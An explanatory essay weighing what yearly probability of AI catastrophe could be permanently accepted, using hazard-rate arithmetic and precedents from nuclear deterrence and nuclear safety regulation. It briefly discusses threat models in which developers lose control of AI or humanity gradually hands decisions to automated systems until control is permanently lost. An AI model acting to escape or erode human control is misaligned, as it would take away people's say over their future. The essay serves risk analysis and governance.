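# How much yearly risk of AI catastrophe could be accepted permanently

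## The question and its terms

Advanced artificial intelligence, meaning systems that match or outperform people at most intellectual work, could bring very large benefits but could also cause a catastrophe. Terrorists might use such systems to acquire biological weapons, criminals might use them to attack power grids, and developers might lose control of them. Governments and companies can try to end the danger permanently, or they can hold it down year after year with rules, monitoring and defences, and live with the remaining risk. An *indefinitely managed regime* takes the second approach with no planned end. The question is what yearly probability of catastrophe, if any, people could accept permanently from such a regime.

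### Ending the danger or holding it down

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, wants AI governance to aim at *existential security*, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, so that the total over all time is small. The group rejects the view that managing existential risk can be a continual process in which the risk never becomes negligible, because any risk that is not negligible adds up to near certainty given enough time.

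The group sketches several ways to end the danger. States could agree on a moratorium that stops AI development beyond some threshold. A single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, could enforce safety on everyone else. Or developers could push defensive uses of AI ahead of offensive ones and keep them there. The moratorium and the defensive lead seem to require continual upkeep, since a moratorium works only while states keep cooperating and controlling access to computing power, and a defensive lead can shrink. The group admits that mistakes by the builders of a single enforcer could lock humanity into a dystopia. It also wants any such arrangement to have a long "expected time to failure", which for a steady risk is the reciprocal of the yearly probability of failure. So people who want to end the danger also need a number for acceptable yearly risk, if only to judge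 when they have succeeded.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that humanity should not build AI systems that could lead to extinction until it is justifiably confident of a good outcome.

Others think AI safety will be a permanent task. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people will probably never solve the safety problems "perfectly" and will have to muddle through piece by piece, because even current models resemble biological systems in their complexity more than they resemble ordinary software. In *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* (transformative AI), Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that the acute period of risk has to end at some point, and that ending it requires a regime that is exclusive, benevolent, stable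 and successful at making AI systems do what people intend. He thought such a regime might be very difficult to establish. In the title of a later essay, he instead described AI safety as a "neverending institutional challenge", and he opened the essay with Plutarch's remark that politics is a way of life, unlike an ocean voyage, which ends when the ship arrives.

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly treat AI risk as something to manage continuously. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can never reduce the risks to "precisely zero" but can make them very small. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from November 2026,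 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. The proposed limits apply to capability and do not specify how much risk would remain.

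### Why management needs a number

A "very small" risk could mean almost anything. Anyone who chooses to manage a danger accepts some level of risk, and if nobody names that level, it is whatever the regime happens to produce. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that a company necessarily accepts some risk when it decides to train or release a powerful model. Their example is a release that adds 0.01% to the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. They argue that setting a limit beforehand guards against motivated reasoning, in which people find an estimate acceptable because they already want to go ahead. In an indefinite regime, people with good commercial or military reasons to allow a little more risk would face that temptation every year.

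The answer needs a basis as well as a figure. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), setting criteria means defining how much risk is acceptable and on what basis. The basis matters a great deal here because a limit that protects each individual could be very different from one that protects the whole human future.

Refusing to give a number is a legitimate answer, but it needs a reason. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, allows for refusal. Its first test for any industrial risk is whether the risk is so great "or the outcome so unacceptable" that society must refuse it altogether. Someone who objects to the probability will change their mind if engineers lower it enough, but someone who objects to the outcome will not. Others might refuse because nobody could tell whether a regime was meeting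 a very small limit.

The regulators did not think the possibility of a terrible accident was enough to rule out nuclear power. They wrote that if the costs of a very large accident were certain, probably no benefit would lead people to accept them, except avoiding an even greater misfortune. They concluded that any comparison of costs and benefits had to take the accident's probability into account. One of the main disputes is whether this reasoning still holds when the accident could kill everyone.

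### The catastrophe and the two reference events

A *civilization-scale catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity, destroys civilization or permanently removes human control. *Extinction* is the narrower case in which no humans remain alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a disaster killing billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. People live in very different places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction by wrecking the world's institutions must also explain what would kill the survivors.

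Two reference events serve as test cases for every method of setting a limit in the sections that follow:

- **Extinction**, counted as 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive.
- **A catastrophe that kills 800 million people**, one person in ten.

Extinction would kill ten times as many people as the smaller event, but the two also differ in what can happen afterwards. After the smaller event, more than 7 billion people remain who can bury the dead, find out what went wrong, and change or scrap the regime. After extinction, nobody can do any of this, and no later generations follow. Some methods count only the tenfold difference in deaths, while others treat extinction as a different kind of loss. Applying each method to both events shows which approach it takes. The death toll does not determine whether the survivors of the smaller event could rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that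 two catastrophes with similar losses could lead to very different futures, depending on whether knowledge, coordination and the capacity to reconstruct survive.

Neither event covers an outcome that many people who worry about AI fear just as much, the permanent loss of human control without mass death. Humans might stay numerous, healthy and even rich while losing any real say over where civilization goes. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one route to it. People and institutions hand decision after decision to automated systems because those systems are more capable or cheaper, each handover is reasonable taken singly, and together they wear away the institutions through which anyone could object or reverse course. The result counts as existential only if the loss is permanent. Their accounting keeps this possibility apart from the deadly ones:

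P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without any such catastrophe)

In this formula, "catastrophe" means a specified civilization-scale disaster, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control after such a disaster. Gradual loss of control falls in the last term. A method that counts deaths gives that term no weight, so a regime could meet a limit on deaths every year and still end with people no longer in charge. Any death-based limit in the later sections has this gap.

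### Probability per year

The *annual probability*, or *hazard rate*, written *h*, is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The condition is needed because extinction can happen only once, and a disaster that killed 800 million people would surely change the regime that failed to prevent it.

A probability of catastrophe means little unless it is tied to a period of time and a specific event. A one-in-a-hundred chance spread over the coming century is a much smaller risk than a one-in-a-hundred chance every year. The Health and Safety Executive defined risk as the combination of chance and consequences, and noted that any estimate involves the probability, the event it refers to and the severity of the result. So extinction and the death of 800 million people each have their own *h*.

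*h* need not stay the same from year to year. Amodei objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. He is right, and an indefinitely managed regime would make no sense otherwise. But his point bears on how anyone might meet a limit and doesn't settle what the limit should be.

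Some risks come from a single event, while others accumulate each year. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Nick Bostrom appears to have originated this distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. A *step risk* comes from passing into a new condition, and a *state risk* comes from remaining in one. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered a step risk when they wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a fear that proved unfounded. The risk from a test or a launch is over once it has gone well. An asteroid strike is a state risk. The chance that one hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029, because there is another year in which it can happen. People have a reason to cut a state risk as soon as they can, because every year of delay adds to the total,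 but with a step risk there is no general presumption for hurrying or for waiting.

The same entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. If AI poses only a step risk, the question of a permanent yearly limit hardly arises. Humanity would need a limit for one dangerous transition, and would afterwards be safe or not.

The risk from AI may not end once the systems are built. Nuclear weapons took a few years to build, and the danger of nuclear war has lasted ever since. Convergence Analysis says the world is still not secure from that danger, because deterrence works only as far as the leaders of nuclear powers behave rationally. The group adds that dangerous AI systems could spread much faster than nuclear weapons, because thieves can copy a trained model but not a bomb. One-time risks also become yearly risks when people keep taking them. If companies release *n* new models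 a year and each release carries a small, independent chance *p* of catastrophe, the annual probability is close to *n* × *p* for as long as the releases continue.

### Individual and societal risk

*Individual risk* is the yearly chance that the hazard kills one particular person. It is meaningful only for people exposed to the hazard. The Health and Safety Executive gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average risk of death is useless because most people never take part. For a chemical works or a reactor, analysts calculate the risk to someone who lives a given distance from the site. A global AI catastrophe would put everyone at risk. If it caused extinction, each person's individual risk would be *h*. If it killed 800 million people, individual risk would average a tenth of *h*, though some people would surely face more than others.

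*Societal risk* is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one kills. People tend to react more strongly to one disaster than to the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents. British regulators attribute this partly to the other losses a disaster brings. Besides killing people, the Chernobyl nuclear accident disrupted a whole district, destroyed a plant and frightened people in other countries.

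Safety engineers check both the risk to an individual and the risk to society. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016), written for the dams it oversees, set separate tests for the person most at risk and for the population as a whole. The two measures differ most for extinction, because a yearly chance of death that any single person would ignore next to the ordinary risks of driving or illness is also a yearly chance of losing the entire species.

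### Tolerable and acceptable risk

Safety regulation distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk, though the two words mean about the same in everyday speech. The distinction goes back to the British nuclear debate. After a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk. In the resulting document, an acceptable risk is one that people are prepared to take "pretty well as it is". A tolerable risk is one they put up with for the sake of something else and continue to monitor.

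FERC, adapting the British work, lists four conditions for a tolerable risk:

- Society is willing to live with the risk so as to secure certain benefits.
- Society does not regard the risk as negligible or ignore it.
- Society is confident that the owner is managing the risk properly.
- The owner keeps the risk under review and reduces it further where practicable.

The last condition is usually called *ALARP*, "as low as reasonably practicable", and it requires the owner to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the gain. Risk below the tolerable range is *broadly acceptable*, meaning it is so small that regulators normally ask for no further reduction. Regulators rule out risk above the range, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it.

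Dams and reactors fit these conditions fairly well. An AI regime with no end date fits them less well, partly because the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. The Health and Safety Executive pointed out that a dam endangers the people nearby while people further away share its benefits, and that society can also shift risk on to a future generation. Under an indefinite regime, most of those who bear the risk are not yet born and cannot be asked what they are willing to live with. Public confidence in the owner is also a weak guarantee, because it can be mistaken.

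Review is the hardest condition to carry over from nuclear regulation to AI. Nuclear operators must log and report every significant incident, so inspectors can learn from it, and reactors need consent to restart after each periodic inspection. AI regulators could learn from near misses and smaller accidents, but not from extinction, because nobody would be left to review it.

EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks* reports that Bill Callaghan, then chair of Britain's Health and Safety Commission, said risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated" when he launched a later guide to these principles. He was talking about risks at work, and his remark makes sense largely because the regulator, the industry and the rest of society are still there to tighten the rules after a fatal workplace accident.

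### Indefinite and permanent

An *indefinite* arrangement has no end date but can be reconsidered, whereas a *permanent* one never ends. Altman's proposed limits are indefinite, since he expects to revise them. The rules for dams are also indefinite, because FERC describes managing the risk as "a continuous process of review and action".

Today's limits on tolerable risk were developed around facilities that eventually close, so nuclear regulators have never had to decide what yearly risk to accept permanently from any single plant. Operators who want to run a British reactor beyond its agreed period must compare it with modern standards, which rise partly because technology improves and the public expects more. The Health and Safety Executive wrote that every plant eventually reaches a point where the regulator requires the operator to close it or the operator decides that further improvements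 cost too much.

A yearly limit on the risk of AI catastrophe can work in two ways. It can be a ceiling, with the regime under constant pressure to push the real risk lower, which is how tolerability works. Or it can be a level at which everyone stops trying to reduce the risk, which is closer to what regulators mean by "acceptable". Accepting a level of risk permanently, in the strict sense, means agreeing that it never has to fall further. That is a much bigger concession than tolerating the same level under review. Someone might sensibly live with a yearly risk *h* for thirty years while researchers look for a way out, but refuse to live with it forever. An indefinite regime can slide into permanent acceptance without anyone deciding on it, because the regime sets no date by which someone has to decide.

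## How a yearly probability adds up over time

Setting a yearly limit for a regime with no end date requires working out the total risk it allows over time. Convergence Analysis warns that lasting risks build up to near certainty. This is true if the yearly risk stays the same, but if it falls fast enough, the total need not approach certainty, even in a regime that lasts indefinitely.

### A constant yearly rate

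If the annual probability of catastrophe is *h*, humanity gets through the first year with probability 1 − *h*. It gets through the second year, given the first, with the same probability, and so on. The chance of getting through *T* years is therefore

S(T) = (1 − h)^T ≈ e^(−hT)

The approximation works when *h* is small, because the natural logarithm of 1 − *h* is then close to −*h*. It depends only on the product *hT*, so a risk of 1 in 100 a year for a century and a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for ten thousand years both leave about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

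The average wait until the catastrophe, *W*, is 1/*h* years. The wait includes the first year, and with probability 1 − *h* the catastrophe doesn't happen that year and the average remaining wait is still *W*. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *h*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*h*. Catastrophe becomes as likely as not sooner than that, after about 0.693/*h* years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Yearly probability | Average wait | Risk over a century | Risk over 10,000 years | Catastrophe as likely as not by |
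|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 63% | almost 100% | 69 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 9.5% | 99.995% | 693 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 1% | 63% | 6,930 years |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.01% | 1% | 693,000 years |

Average waits can be falsely reassuring. A catastrophe that happens on average once in a thousand years has almost a 10% chance of happening in the first hundred. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who has worked on the risk of nuclear war since the 1980s, makes this point in an essay for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, using an example from gliding, which he does himself. Some glider pilots dive from about 2,000 feet and skim the runway at 150 miles an hour. Hellman considers the manoeuvre 99.9% safe each time but won't do it, because a pilot who does it a hundred times has roughly a 10% chance of dying. The pilot also grows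 more confident with each success, though the danger stays the same.

The formula applies to both reference events, but a catastrophe that kills 800 million people could happen again if the survivors rebuilt the population and went back to the same arrangements. At a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, they should expect about ten such disasters in 10,000 years.

### When the total stays bounded

If the yearly probability changes over time, with *h*₁ for the first year, *h*₂ for the second and so on, the chance that the catastrophe never happens is the infinite product (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)…. If the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + … grows without limit, this product is zero and catastrophe is certain eventually. If the sum is finite and no single year's probability is 1, there is some chance that the catastrophe never happens.

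The proof is short. Since 1 − *h* is never larger than e^(−*h*), the chance of surviving *T* years is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first *T* hazards, which goes to zero if the sum keeps growing. In the other direction, the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than their probabilities added together. So if all the yearly hazards there will ever be add up to 5%, the risk for all time is at most 5%. (If they add up to 1 or more, the same reasoning works from the year after which the remainder comes to less than 1.)

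If the yearly risk falls towards zero too slowly, the chance of avoiding catastrophe still shrinks towards zero over time. Suppose the hazard in year *t* is 1 in (100 + *t*). It starts at about 1%, drops to 1 in 200 after a century and reaches 1 in 1,000 after nine centuries. The chance of surviving *T* years is then exactly 100/(100 + *T*), which is 50% after one century and 10% after nine, and it keeps falling towards zero.

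Toby Ord works through two cases in his book *The Precipice*. In the first, humanity brings existential risk down to 1% a century and holds it there. It then lasts another 100 centuries on average, which is only about 5% of the time that humans have already survived. In the second, the risk starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. These hazards add up to 10%, and the exact product

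(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × …

comes to about 90.5%. Humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however many centuries passed.

In the second case, the risk would fall slowly, and after ten centuries it would still be about 0.35% a century. When a hazard falls by a fixed fraction each period, its sum over all periods is the starting hazard divided by that fraction, so the starting level matters as much as the trend. If the risk started at 1% a *year* and also fell by a tenth per century, the yearly hazards would add up to about 9.5. That sum is finite, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever would still be less than 1 in 10,000.

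Ord thinks it may be easier than it sounds to keep reducing the risk, because some work done now protects many later centuries. People do not have to rebuild their understanding of the risks, or the institutions that manage them, each century. He also suggests that the number of new man-made dangers may be limited. However, old dangers linger, new ones may keep arriving, and technology tends to get cheaper and reach more people. An AI regime could easily improve its safeguards every year while the yearly risk stayed level, because more developers were training more capable systems.

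A constant yearly risk can also keep the total risk low if the future is finite. Michael Aird, in a commentary on Ord's book, supposed that some insurmountable limit, such as the death of the last stars, arrives in a trillion years. If humanity got existential risk down to 1 in 100 trillion a year and kept it there, the total over all time would be about 1%. In general, to keep total risk below a small figure *R* for *T* years, a constant yearly risk can be about *R*/*T*. With *R* at 1%, that is 1 in a million for a future of ten thousand years and 1 in 100 million for a future of a million years.

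Someone still has to choose the time horizon *T*, and making it ten times longer makes the yearly limit ten times lower. The calculation can't determine how much of that future we have a duty to protect, which is the moral question behind Ord's idea of existential security.

### When nobody knows the rate

The calculations so far have treated *h* as known, but for AI it isn't. Suppose people think it equally likely that the true rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then about 50%. Averaging the two rates first, which gives about 1 in 200, and putting that average into the formula wrongly gives a chance of less than 1%.

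When the yearly risk is uncertain, the right method is to calculate the chance of survival under each possible rate and then average those chances. At a risk of 1 in 100 a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000. At 1 in a million a year, it is 99.9%. If the two rates are equally likely, the average chance of survival is about 50%.

Either every year is dangerous or every year is safe, as if a single coin toss had decided them all. Averaging the rates is a mistake because it amounts to tossing a new coin each year. Over a thousand years, hundreds would then be dangerous, and humanity would almost surely perish in one of them.

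After a century without catastrophe, people living under such a regime should cut their belief in the 1-in-100 rate from 50% to about 27%, and after five centuries to less than 1%. Their estimate of the next year's risk would fall steadily, even though the true rate, whichever it was, stayed the same. If the catastrophe is extinction, people could only ever revise their estimate downward, because nobody would survive to revise it upward.

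The 50% chance of survival is not very reassuring for a regulator, because it comes entirely from the belief that the tiny rate might be the true one. Someone who gave that rate only a 5% chance of being true would get a 5% chance of surviving the thousand years. Over short periods, the average rate is nearly right. It gives a 4.9% risk over the first decade, compared with 4.8% by the correct method, so a regime can't use its uncertainty about the rate to justify a high risk next year.

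Economists faced the same problem in deciding how much weight to give future generations. The *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, commissioned by the British government, found no good reason to count future people's welfare for much less than ours, except that those people might never exist. It therefore discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for the chance of extinction. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay, calculates that if this rate never changed, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000. The essay describes the century figure as plausible but argues that the longer-term figures make survival look far too unlikely, partly because nobody can be sure that the rate is fixed.

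The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks 0.1% a year is too high. In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), he puts the rate at 0.01% a year or less. A rate of 0.01% would raise the chance of surviving 10,000 years to about 37%. His figure is more a judgement than a measurement, but someone who found both rates equally credible would expect the same chance of surviving 10,000 years as under a constant rate of about 0.017%, which is closer to his figure.

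Ng's other objection, which matters more for a managed regime, is that a discount rate takes the chance of extinction as given. That is reasonable for a collision with a large asteroid, but not for dangers that people create and can reduce. Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, gives the example of a house threatened by bushfire, whose owner has less reason to spend money on interior decoration but more reason to clear the ground around it. By the same logic, a high yearly risk of AI catastrophe would be a reason to spend more on reducing it, and the 0.1% is not a level of risk that economists had found acceptable.

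### The case of nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the closest existing example of a regime that must be managed indefinitely. Governments have relied on it for about seventy years, with no end date. James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, said in 2009 that the country would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". Robert McNamara, who held the same office during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, thought that combining human fallibility with nuclear weapons indefinitely would "destroy nations". In a letter to the journal Inference (2018), Hellman wrote that, as far as he could discover, no government relying on deterrence had estimated the risk that it would fail.

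Fifty years without a nuclear war is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any yearly risk from zero to 6%. Because that range is so wide, Hellman split the catastrophe into smaller failures, as engineers do for reactors. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) lists four for a crisis involving Cuba: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. Hellman put the starting events at 6% a year, the chance that one became a major crisis at about a third, and the chance that the crisis then went nuclear at 10% to 50%. With the same range for the last step, the risk of full-scale war by this route is 0.02% to 0.5% a year, the estimate Hellman gave in 2008. He treats it as a lower bound because it covers only one route to war.

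Hellman later used a cruder method in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021). He rules out a 10% yearly risk of nuclear war because the world had survived 66 years of deterrence. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean that present policies could run for about 1,000 years, through some fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis. That leaves 1% as his estimate to the nearest power of ten, which covers a range from a third of a percent to 3%. Across that range, a child born today with a life expectancy of 85 years would have a 25% to 92% chance of living to see a nuclear war.

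The lower bound is the weak point of Hellman's estimate. At 0.1% a year, the chance of 66 years without nuclear war is 94%, while at 1% it is only about 50%, so the absence of nuclear war alone favours the lower rate. Hellman's case depends on how dangerous the near misses were, and participants in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about that. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at one in a hundred. Other estimates are lower than Hellman's, though not by much. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* estimates about 0.38% a year for those two countries.

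In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf says that any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable and that people don't need numbers to see it. Hellman wants to set an acceptable yearly rate but has never settled on one. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he asks whether 0.01% or 0.001% a year would be acceptable but doesn't choose. In his 2021 chapter, he calls 1 in 100 million a year acceptable because it is comparable to the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike. He has also borrowed a criterion from a 1957 report by Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that accidental detonations should cause no more expected deaths than natural disasters do. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*, he applied it to full-scale war and got about 1 in 200,000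 a year, 500 times the asteroid-based rate.

Hellman argued in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985) that nuclear war was a mathematical certainty as long as its probability stayed above zero, even if the probability varied over time, and that only a world that had moved beyond war could escape. This is wrong if the probability falls fast enough that its sum over all years is finite. By 2020 his view had changed, and he suggested that the maximum acceptable probability might decrease over time, because a value that would be unacceptable over a century might be acceptable over a decade. At 0.1% a year, the risk is 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century. A limit that tightens on a schedule suits an indefinite regime much better than a fixed one, provided the yearly limits add up to a small enough total.

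In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye rejects the claim that nuclear war is inevitable. He objects that coin-tossing arguments treat each year as independent, whereas people react to danger. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962. People do react to danger, but the calculation doesn't require independence. Each year's hazard is already the chance of catastrophe given everything that has happened up to then, so the chance of surviving many years is still the product of the yearly survival chances. Caution can keep catastrophe from being inevitable only if it lasts and the hazards shrink quickly enough.

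Nye gives an example in which the yearly risk falls fast enough to keep the total low. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, calculated that if the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and each year's figure is 80% of the last, the total for all time is 5%. "We can live moral lives with that probability," Nye writes. But this requires a very steep decline, to about 0.1% a year after ten years, 0.01% after twenty and 1 in 80,000 after thirty. Hellman thinks that the risk has recently risen. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compares deterrence to a global game of Russian roulette, in which the world pulled the trigger once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine and once a year during it.

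## Limits on the risk to each person: nuclear regulation

Hellman could find no government that had estimated the yearly risk of its own nuclear deterrent failing, but nuclear power regulators have used yearly risk limits since the 1980s. Their basic method is to cap the probability that a plant will kill the person most exposed to it in a given year. This works well for a reactor near a town, but it permits a surprising amount of risk when the hazard threatens the whole world.

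### Britain's three zones

Before the 1980s, British officials tended to leave judgments about the size of industrial risks to experts. Some experts thought the public couldn't grasp the figures, or only wanted to hear that there was no risk. Sir Frank Layfield disagreed in his Sizewell B report, writing that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its guidelines in February 1988 and invited comments. It revised them in 1992, after Michael Barnes had examined them at the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) then extended the approach to the other industries HSE regulates.

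The framework has three zones, for unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risks. To set the boundaries, HSE first found that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE made that figure the limit for workers and decided that the limit for members of the public should be at least ten times lower, which gives 1 in 10,000 a year. That limit happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

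The lower boundary is 1 in a million a year for both workers and the public. That is roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, and tiny compared with the ordinary chance of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

Barnes wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for any member of the public at Hinkley Point. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the general ceiling but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear power stations, because new stations could broadly achieve it. So the British limits reflect what engineers can do as well as what people should have to accept. HSE thought most people living near a modern station would be at or near the 1-in-a-million level.

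### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors under a law that requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. For two decades American regulators approved reactors without quantifying the remaining risk, and until 1975 they had no method for calculating it. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged it to set numerical goals after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. The commissioners tried out a draft for two years and adopted a final policy in August 1986.

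The policy starts with two goals in words. People should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be no greater than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity. The commissioners then chose two numbers to judge whether plants meet these goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the yearly risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
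- For people living within ten miles, the yearly risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

In the 1980s, accidents killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer killed about 2 in every 1,000. One thousandth of each figure gives the absolute limits:

0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million a year, for prompt death

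0.002 × 0.001 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million a year, for fatal cancer

The commissioners chose 0.1% because they thought it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. Many companies had asked for 1%. The commissioners also said that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so their choice left some margin.

A limit set as a share of other risks changes when those risks change. Analysts still use the 1980s baseline, but about 227,000 Americans died in accidents in 2022, many of them from drug overdoses. Recalculating with that year's deaths would loosen the limit on reactors to nearly 7 in 10 million a year, because more people were dying of other causes. If advanced AI made medicine and transport much safer, the same rule would tighten the limit on AI itself, because 0.1% of the remaining risk would be smaller.

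#### Working targets inside the plant

Nobody can observe a person's 5-in-10-million risk directly, so engineers work with targets for events inside the plant. In 1990 the commissioners endorsed a benchmark that core damage, in which the reactor's fuel loses its cooling and may melt, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For new designs of the conventional type, they also accepted a target of at most a one-in-ten chance that the containment building fails once the core is damaged. Together the two targets imply a serious release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years of operation.

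The 1986 policy had also suggested a stricter guideline, that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years, but it did not define "large release." NRC staff tried for several years to define it and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve. Regulators later settled on a narrower measure, the frequency of large releases early enough to kill people before they can evacuate, with a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year.

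None of these figures is a condition for getting a licence. NRC staff tried to change this in their draft of Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. The draft would have required applicants to show that their plants met the two 0.1% goals, but the commissioners rejected the idea (White, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, 2024). The final rule, which the agency unveiled in March 2026, requires applicants to propose their own "comprehensive risk metrics", which must be acceptable to the NRC (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

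#### Dropping the duty to go lower

American radiation rules include a version of ALARP called ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations while keeping the limits on radiation doses. The agency argues that people have read ALARA as a demand to cut doses "without a reasonable stopping point". Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told Fortune (2026) that the principle had created a "moving target" for regulation. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses in some cases, though doses would stay below the limits.

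The cap for the public is 100 millirem (1 millisievert) a year. By HSE's estimate for workers, a person who receives that dose every year runs a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 25 times the NRC's cancer goal. Steady pressure to reduce doses helps keep actual exposure well below the cap. The NRC would replace ALARA with a graded approach to doses below the cap. If that approach proved weak, operators could stop reducing doses once they met the cap, and people would in effect have accepted that level of risk permanently.

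The British framework has a level at which risk reduction can stop, 1 in a million a year. If an AI regime has no such level, companies will complain that the target keeps moving, but setting one means someone has to defend it as a risk worth accepting permanently.

### Applying the limits to a world catastrophe

Suppose a catastrophe has a yearly probability *h* and kills a fraction *f* of everyone alive. An average person's yearly risk of dying in it is then

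individual risk = *f* × *h*

A limit *L* on individual risk therefore allows a yearly probability of up to *L*/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of people killed (1 for extinction and 0.1 for the catastrophe that kills 800 million people).

| Limit on one person's yearly risk of death | Allowed *h*, extinction | Allowed *h*, 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| British ceiling for the public: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
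| British benchmark for new reactors: 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" line: 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| US goal for prompt death: 5 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200,000 |

The British ceiling would allow a 1% risk of human extinction per century, or a nearly 10% risk per century of losing 800 million people. The American goal is 200 times stricter and would allow about a 0.5% risk of extinction over ten thousand years.

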